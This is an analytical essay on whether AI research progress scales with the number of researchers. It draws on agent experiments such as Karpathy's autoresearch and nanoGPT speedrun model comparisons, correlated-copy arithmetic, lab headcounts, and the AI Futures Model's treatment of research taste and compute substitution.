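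Models do worse when a task has no clear score. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. They are improving at such tasks too, and METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

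The work inside AI companies may be harder for agents than any of these tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google about the tasks their own staff give to agents. By extrapolating from benchmarks, he estimates that in September the best models should have succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. Much of this gap comes from comparing different models, and the ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam matched the models. He also discusses the objection that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

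If the internal figures are roughly right, people have to check a lot of the agents' work, so the number of useful copies depends on how many people are free to check it. Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, written for Epoch AI, is "no".

### Seven hundred changes by one agent

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let an agent work for about two days on training a small language model. He called the system autoresearch. The agent changed the code, trained the model briefly, and kept the change if the result improved. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, all of which Karpathy had missed when he tuned the code by hand. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the changes it kept also worked on a model with twice as many layers, cutting its training time by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

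About one attempt in 35 succeeded. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, each kept change made training about 0.6% faster, and each attempt about 0.016% faster. By comparison, Muon alone made the speedrun's training 26% faster. Cunningham and Shetty report that two changes AI systems contributed to the speedrun improved it by only about 1.2% and 0.9%.

Some of the twenty kept changes may be worthless. If one useless change in a hundred looks like an improvement by luck, 700 attempts will produce about seven false improvements. The kept changes included new random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine a model's starting state, and there is little reason to expect a lucky seed to help a different model. The test on the larger model checked all the changes together, so we can't tell from it how many of them helped.

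We can't tell from the totals how quickly the gains declined. Garry's List mentions a shorter series on a larger set-up in which Karpathy's system ran 276 experiments and kept 29, or about one in ten, compared with one in 35 in the longer series. The shorter series kept more changes than the longer one, so the two counts must come from separate runs or use different standards for an improvement. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that the success rate fell over time.

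A second two-day run would probably gain less than the first. Cunningham and Shetty argue that one agent may do as well as one person working for a week, but running it twice does not produce two weeks of work. Suppose the first run found 80% of the improvement this agent could ever find, measured on a log scale. If a second run found 80% of the remainder, it would make training only another 2.3% faster, and further runs could never bring the total much above 15%.

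The agent in Autoresearch could learn from each result before trying the next change, so its 700 attempts were not independent guesses. In a comment on Hacker News, Karpathy gave this as one reason Autoresearch differs from ordinary hyperparameter tuning, the automatic search for good values of a program's settings. He conceded that the agent tends to do something similar to tuning unless it gets more specific instructions. A hundred agents starting at the same time would have to share results to gain the same advantage.

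### A stronger model or more time

*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a larger comparison by the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun devoted to optimizers. It measures how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed. The table's shares for the first 24 hours are converted from the models' scores at 24 hours.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by its best result | Length of that run |
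|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Opus 5 closed as much of the gap in one day as GPT-5.6 Sol did in six. Longer runs had diminishing returns, at least for the best model, Fable 5. It closed 41% of the gap on its first day and averaged about 5 percentage points a day after that.

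These results compare different models rather than teams of different sizes, so they can't show whether several copies of GPT-5.6 Sol could have matched Opus 5 in a day. If the share of the gap closed grows with the square root of the number of agents, it would take about four copies. With an exponent of 0.34, the figure implied by the survey answers on having 900 times the labour, it would take six or seven. If GPT-5.6 Sol can't find some of the ideas Opus 5 used, even a thousand copies might not be enough.

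The comparison isn't perfectly controlled either. The runs differed in length and in the software around the model, which can matter a lot. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap in 3.6 days with Prime Intellect's own agent software, but only 46% in 5.1 days with another program. The table also shows each model's best result, which favours models with more runs or luckier ones. The human record-holders' methods are public, so a model may be partly reproducing them.

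*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a METR pilot study in which people worked alongside the agents. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

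Because assignment was random, this is unusually good evidence that a stronger assistant helps, though on only one task. But a person who works 1.8 times as fast isn't necessarily as good as 1.8 people. Two people with Opus 4.6 who worked for 4.4 hours each would have put in more total time, but they might well have achieved less because they would have had to divide up the task and combine their changes.

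### Varying the size of the team

Trammell proposes testing larger and larger groups of agents, which would supply the missing comparison, and suggests nanoGPT training as a suitable problem. Such a test could build on existing work. METR (2026) used a constrained version of the nanoGPT speedrun as one of five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5, and Anthropic ran the tests mentioned earlier on teams of up to a hundred agents.

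Developers can already run far larger teams than that. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 agents rewrote Prime Intellect's agent software in another programming language over two weeks. The agents processed over 200 billion tokens and sent one another 16,758 messages, or about eight per agent. They needed so few messages partly because the job was easy to divide. The old program defined what each part of the new one should do, and the agents could sort the parts by dependency. Researchers rarely have such a plan. There was also no smaller team to compare with, so 200 agents might have finished almost as quickly.

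A good version of Trammell's test would vary both the number of agents and the strength of the model, for instance with 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies of a weak model and of a strong one. It would also need to run each team size twice, once with a fixed number of chips per agent, so that bigger teams can run more experiments, and once with the same total number of chips for every team. If Epoch AI is right that laboratories lack computing power, bigger teams should do much better in the first version and only slightly better in the second. A laboratory deciding whether to hire people without buying more chips needs the second result.

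Suppose progress levels off at 16 agents, all copies of the same model. There may be a limit on how much work can be done at once, or the copies may all have the same ideas. An experimenter could test this by replacing half of them with an equally strong model from another company. If the mixed team does much better, the copies were probably short of ideas. If it does no better, the limit on parallel work is the more likely explanation.

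### Copies that share blind spots

The effect of shared blind spots depends on whether a test can identify the best result. Suppose the quality of each copy's attempt is normally distributed, with a correlation of ρ between any two copies. If a test can accurately score every attempt, the expected advantage of the best of n copies over a single copy is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for n independent agents. When ρ is 0.5, the best of 100 copies is on average about as good as the best of 16 independent agents.

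When no test exists, the copies can only pool their opinions, for instance by averaging their estimates of how promising an experiment is. Averaging removes the errors that differ between copies but leaves those they share. If ρ is now the correlation between the copies' errors, n copies are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation between copies | Independent agents that 100 copies are worth when a test picks the best attempt | Independent judges that 100 copies are worth when they average their opinions |
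|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | about 70 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 2 |
| 0.9 | between 2 and 3 | 1.1 |

So adding copies may help a lot with making code faster and hardly at all with choosing a research direction, even if the correlation is the same for both. METR found a similar division in what models do well, but it measured the models' ability, not the value of adding more copies.

Trammell expects the biases of copies of today's AI models to be highly correlated, but gives no figure. Someone with the logs of Prime Intellect's runs could estimate the correlation by comparing how often two runs of the same model found the same improvements with how often runs of two different models did.

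### From agents to people

A laboratory using such results to plan its hiring would have to correct for several differences between copies of an agent and new hires, and these don't all bias the results in the same direction. New hires come from different universities and have worked on different problems, so they are less likely than copies to miss the same things. An experiment with copies would therefore underestimate what more people can add. The difference could be largest where researchers have to judge ideas before testing them. The researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed with each other barely more often than chance. This is a reason to doubt any one researcher's judgment, but it may also mean that their mistakes are fairly independent, in which case averaging their opinions would help.

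Coordination, by contrast, favors agents. A new copy can start with all the team's code and results in front of it, while a new employee may need months of a senior colleague's help. Even so, agents sometimes duplicate each other's work, as happened with the two agents that built the same features within minutes. Trammell points out that an AI model, unlike a person, presumably won't quit a leading laboratory to start a competitor, so a company keeps the benefit of an extra agent more reliably than that of an extra star researcher.

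The choice of task may matter most. Ideas for speeding up a small training run can be tested in minutes and judged by one clear score, which favors whoever makes the most attempts. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well where ideas are this quick and inexpensive to test, such as in improving prompts and the software around a model. They expect much less in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, because learning whether an idea works at scale can take a very large run. A laboratory that can afford only a few such runs a year gains little from a thousand more suggestions unless it can tell which ones are good.

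## How forecasts turn headcount into progress

Until someone runs such experiments at scale, forecasters have to measure research effort another way, and the easiest is to count the leading laboratories' employees. Rough counts are public, but they include everyone from researchers to sales staff.

### How many people the laboratories employ

Anthropic had a little over 5,000 employees in 2026. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts its revenue over the previous twelve months at $6.6 million per employee. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Dividing the $33.1 billion total by $6.6 million gives about 5,000 people, and including the last quarter of 2025 would add a few hundred. *The first frontier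 lab files* (Mentat, 2026) also gives roughly 5,000, for June.

Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that near the end of 2023, Anthropic had 300 employees, up from 85 at the start of that year, and OpenAI had 770, up from 375 in February. Anthropic has therefore grown about 17-fold in under three years, a little less than tripling every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

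None of these figures is a count of researchers. A company with billions in revenue needs many people to sell and support its products, so its research staff may grow more slowly than its total staff. If researchers fall from 60% of employees to 40% while the total triples, their number only doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends that laboratories publish their staff numbers by seniority and list researchers separately from engineers. Numbers by seniority would also give a first idea of how many people choose the experiments that everyone else runs.

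### A plain headcount forecast

In the simplest forecast, the pace of improvement is proportional to headcount, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Suppose a laboratory's staff and algorithmic efficiency have both tripled every year. The laboratory has needed three times as many people each year to keep the same pace, and the returns to research effort are ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. If its staff only doubles next year, the pace at the end of the year will be two thirds of today's. If the staff keeps doubling, its algorithmic efficiency will eventually double each year instead of tripling.

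These returns depend heavily on how fast algorithms have improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining small models, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of building a model. If staff tripled every year, the returns would be 0.37 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end.

A heavy tail does not spoil the forecast as long as the mix of people stays the same. If 1% of researchers supply a fifth of a laboratory's total ability both before and after it doubles its staff, total ability doubles too. The forecast goes wrong when the mix changes. Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 loses its ten best researchers and hires 200 people who match its median researcher. Headcount rises by 19% whatever the distribution of ability, but total ability may not:

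| Distribution of ability | Change in headcount | Change in total ability |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 0.42 | +19% | +15% |
| Lognormal, log standard deviation 1 | +19% | +3% |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | +19% | −11% |

A forecaster who thinks the distribution of researchers' contributions has a thin tail can rely on headcount even when people come and go, but one who thinks the tail is very heavy can't be sure even whether progress will speed up or slow down.

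### How the AI Futures Model uses people

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, is much more detailed. It has 33 parameters and treats writing the code for experiments separately from choosing which experiments to run.

The model first adds up coding labour from people and AI systems. It raises the total to the power of about 0.5, to allow for duplicated work. It then combines coding effort with the computing power available for experiments:

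experiment throughput = (a × E^θ + (1 − a) × L^θ)^(1/θ)

L is the coding effort, E is experiment compute raised to the power of 0.65, and a is the weight on compute. This is the same kind of average that Benjamin Jones uses for research tasks, and θ again measures how well plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. The default is −0.155, so the scarcer input matters somewhat more. Finally, the model multiplies throughput by research taste:

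research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Suppose compute and coding have equal weight, and a laboratory doubles its staff without adding chips. Coding effort rises by 41%, and throughput rises by about 19%. If the new people have the same range of taste as the old ones, taste doesn't change, because the model uses the *average* taste of the staff.

Slower expected growth in staff and compute still moves the forecast date later. With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model forecasts superhuman coding in December 2031, about five years later than a version of the *AI 2027* model did. The AI Futures Project attributes about one of those years to lower projections of the leading company's compute and workforce, and another to including experiment compute as an input.

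### What 3.7 times the median implies

The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median one, a figure informed by small surveys of AI researchers. On a log scale, the 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation is ln 3.7 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.42.

That is mild inequality. The top 1% of researchers supply about 2.9% of the total taste. If they all left, the average taste of the remaining staff would fall by about 1.9%. With equal weights on coding and compute, the company would also lose 0.25% of its throughput, so research would slow by about 2% in all. If a random 1% of the staff left instead, the company would lose only the 0.25% of throughput.

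Averaging also implies, oddly, that some hires slow research down. Take a laboratory of 1,000 in which everybody both writes code and chooses experiments. A new hire of average taste speeds up research by 0.025%, entirely through coding. Someone at the 99.9th percentile of taste speeds it up by about 0.26%, or ten times as much. But anyone with less than three quarters of the average taste slows the laboratory down, because lowering the average slows research more than their code speeds it up. About a third of researchers are below that level. This matches Zuckerberg's view of weak hires, but it follows from the averaging, not from evidence about teams. A real laboratory could let those people write code and leave the choice of experiments to others.

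### When the best people choose for everyone

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who summarized the model, objected that the best researchers contribute more than an average suggests because they can set research directions for others. If the top 0.3% have 3.7 times the median taste, averaging gives them only about 1% of the total. The developers replied that the smallest fix would be to replace the average with something else, which they had intended to do but ran out of time for. A more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI system controls, which they thought would be complicated.

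A rough version is still easy to calculate by keeping the same distribution of taste but letting the top 1% choose a larger share of the experiments. The last column assumes that when the top 1% leave, the next best 1% take over their role.

| Share of experiments that the top 1% choose | Fall in taste if they leave and everyone left chooses equally | Fall in taste if the next best take over |
|---|---|---|
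| 1% (the model's average) | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 16% | 6% |
| 50% | 49% | 15% |

So the same people, with the same taste, can be worth 2% of a company's research or nearly half of it. Most of the difference depends on who directs the work and who could replace them, not on how heavy the tail is. These are upper estimates because they assume the company knows who its best researchers are. If it has promoted people partly for luck, losing them reduces its research less.

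Plain averaging undervalues today's best researchers, so it also overstates how much a company would gain from AI that matches them. In the model, AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed. An AI with the median researcher's taste would therefore replace the weaker half of the staff. This would raise taste by 12% under plain averaging, but by only 3% in a company whose top 1% choose half the experiments. An AI as good as the average member of the top 1% would multiply taste by 2.9 under plain averaging, but by only 1.5 in that company.

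### The tail sets the speed of a takeoff

Inequality among human researchers has a much larger effect elsewhere in the model. The model measures an AI's taste in human standard deviations above the median, and assumes that this number rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency). Each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.53. If the log standard deviation of human taste were 1 instead of 0.42, each would multiply taste by 2.7, and the same AI progress would speed up research far more.

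The AI Futures Project uses the gap between top and median researchers, along with two other quantities, to work out whether better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the one before. This happened in 38% of its simulations. The gap therefore has a large influence on the model's forecast of how quickly superintelligence follows automated coding, even though we can learn little from it about the value of hiring another person.

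Kwa questioned whether the pattern continues far enough that someone nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good. The developers answered that the model includes a limit on taste, which slows the growth, but that an exponential is a reasonable approximation near the human range. Nobody has tested the approximation beyond that range.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that some conclusions hold without these assumptions. Its model has 8 parameters, and its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. The model predicts powerful AI from existing trends in compute and automation, even if AI never develops superhuman taste.

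### Can more people make up for fewer chips?

Forecasting progress from headcount also requires an assumption about how easily laboratories can substitute researchers for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

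The result is an elasticity of substitution. At 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, and extra people without it are useless. Above 1, the two inputs are good substitutes, and a company with enough of one can do without much of the other. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 from one version of their model and −0.10 from another. (A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

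The two versions count compute differently. Suppose the price of a calculation halves, wages stay the same, and laboratories respond by buying six times as much compute per employee. This strong response to a modest price change gives an elasticity of about 2.6. But suppose the largest models have also grown sixfold, and researchers need to test ideas near that size. Then each employee still runs the same number of experiments, even though the price of an experiment has tripled. The laboratories haven't replaced expensive experiments with people, so the elasticity is zero.

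Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. Their headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include operations and product staff, which is harmless only if the research share has stayed constant. They estimated many wages from job advertisements and similar sources. Their weakest figure is research compute, which they assumed was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A constant error would do no harm, but a ratio that shifted over the decade could badly distort the second result. Both versions also treat all employees as equally able, so they can't show whether a star needs less compute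 than an ordinary researcher to reach the same result.

How much this matters depends on the size of the expansion. The table gives the speed-up from adding staff while compute stays fixed, assuming that staff and compute start with equal weight and nobody duplicates anyone's work. The AI Futures Model's θ corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the staff | Ten times | A thousand times |
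|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | × 1.5 | × 4.6 | × 330 |
| 0.87 | × 1.4 | × 2.9 | × 13 |
| 0 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

Elasticities of 2.58 and 0.87 give nearly the same answer for a company that doubles its staff, but their answers differ by a factor of 25 for one that adds a thousand AI researchers per person. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with θ at −0.2, even unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold. Ordinary hiring data can't show which elasticity applies in such cases or reveal a ceiling that no company has yet reached.

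A forecaster who has no view on how easily compute can substitute for researchers can weight each input by its share of spending, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does. If salaries are a third of research spending and compute is the rest, doubling staff and tripling compute increases research effort by a factor of 2^(1/3) × 3^(2/3), or about 2.6, with most of the growth coming from compute.

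### Better AI researchers or more of them

Headcount and ability are just as easy to confuse when the researchers are AI systems. A company can run more copies of a model, or it can run a better model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates these with one equation:

effective AI labour = K × C^γ

K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, so it stands in for headcount. C is the model's capability, and γ is the quality–quantity exponent, which converts capability into an equivalent number of copies. The paper measures C as the exponential of the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The paper reports a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3.

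Each extra point on the index then has the same effect as 16% to 35% more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, so one copy of the newer model is worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. The range is wide because small differences in γ compound over 16 points. The estimate of γ is also weak, because it is a ratio of results from two studies that used different tasks and older models.

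The benefit to research as a whole is smaller, because AI labour is only one input. A one-point gain raises research effort by γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. If that share is 20%, the gain is 3% to 6%. According to the paper, AI progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each point added at least 15%. Reaching that would require half of all research spending to go on AI labour, even with γ at 0.3. A separate calculation, based on Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold speed-up, gives about 9% per point since early 2025, but the fourfold figure is described in the paper as very likely too high.

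The equation has the same weakness as headcount times average ability, because both imply that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If quality is only a multiplier, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. The paper finds this implausible. It instead separates capability, the share of research tasks an AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work the AI does per unit of compute.

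In that model, extra copies help only with the tasks AI can do. With the paper's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited copies could speed up research about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. Both limits are proportional to the number of human researchers, because people still have to do the remaining tasks.

### Why headcount is becoming a poorer measure

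People did nearly all the work for most of the period that these models use as evidence, so Whitfill and Wu could assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025, but that assumption no longer holds.

Suppose AI leads 26% of a laboratory's research work, up from almost none a year earlier. If people do the other 74% at the same speed as before, 100 people working with AI complete as much work as 135 did without it. A forecaster who looked only at headcount would miss that increase. But the AI-led 26% of the work may not provide 26% of the value, because cheap AI labour makes it worthwhile to do tasks that nobody would have assigned to a person.

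Spending on AI labour is growing far faster than any workforce. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A staff that triples every year grows 1.7-fold in six months.

Output per person has also risen. Anthropic reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Lines of code are a crude measure of progress, but a count of engineers would not show this increase.

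Headcount would also do little to explain a sudden acceleration. Suppose a laboratory's progress became seven times as fast within a year. If progress rises with the square root of research labour, that requires 49 times the labour. Even if progress rises in proportion to labour, the laboratory would have needed seven times as many researchers almost at once. The acceleration could come from AI labour, larger training runs, better data or a few very good ideas, and we couldn't tell which from the pace alone. A few very good ideas would fit the view that a few researchers contribute most, but AI that runs many more experiments could produce the same jump.

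### Adjusting a headcount forecast

Take a laboratory where research staff, experiment compute and the efficiency of algorithms have all tripled every year. Next year its staff will only double. A plain headcount forecast says that the pace of progress will fall to 0.67 of today's. A forecaster can improve on that in seven steps:

1. **Count research staff.** If only total staff is available, estimate how the research share has changed. Here research staff doubles, so labour is × 2.
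2. **Correct for ability.** If the newcomers are on average 20% less able than the existing staff, average ability falls by 10%, and effective labour is × 1.8. People who leave need the same treatment.
3. **Add AI labour.** If AI goes from leading almost none of the work to leading 26% of it, and that work is as valuable as the rest, labour is × 2.4. If the work has little value, stay close to 1.8.
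4. **Allow for duplication.** With an exponent of 0.5, labour of × 2.4 becomes coding effort of × 1.56. For expansions far beyond anything in the data, also try a ceiling like the one Trammell proposes, above which extra researchers add nothing.
5. **Combine the result with experiment compute.** Use a high and a low elasticity of substitution, since the evidence supports both.
6. **Multiply by the change in taste.** Weight people by how many experiments they choose. In this example the same people stay in charge, so the factor is 1.
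7. **Apply the same steps to past years.** This shows how much research effort had to grow to keep the pace steady. With the AI Futures Model's settings it was × 1.88 a year. Next year's effort grows by × 1.78 if compute triples again, so the new pace is 1.78 ÷ 1.88, or 0.95 of today's.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace in a year if experiment compute triples (today = 1) | Pace in a year if it stays the same |
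|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Over a single year, the choice of elasticity hardly matters, but the supply of chips matters a great deal. Leaving out AI labour lowers the middle estimate from 0.95 to 0.88. If the ten best of the original 1,000 researchers, who chose half of the experiments, leave and the next best take over, the estimate falls to about 0.81. Their departure would lower the estimate more than leaving out all of the AI labour does, yet it would reduce the headcount by half a percent.
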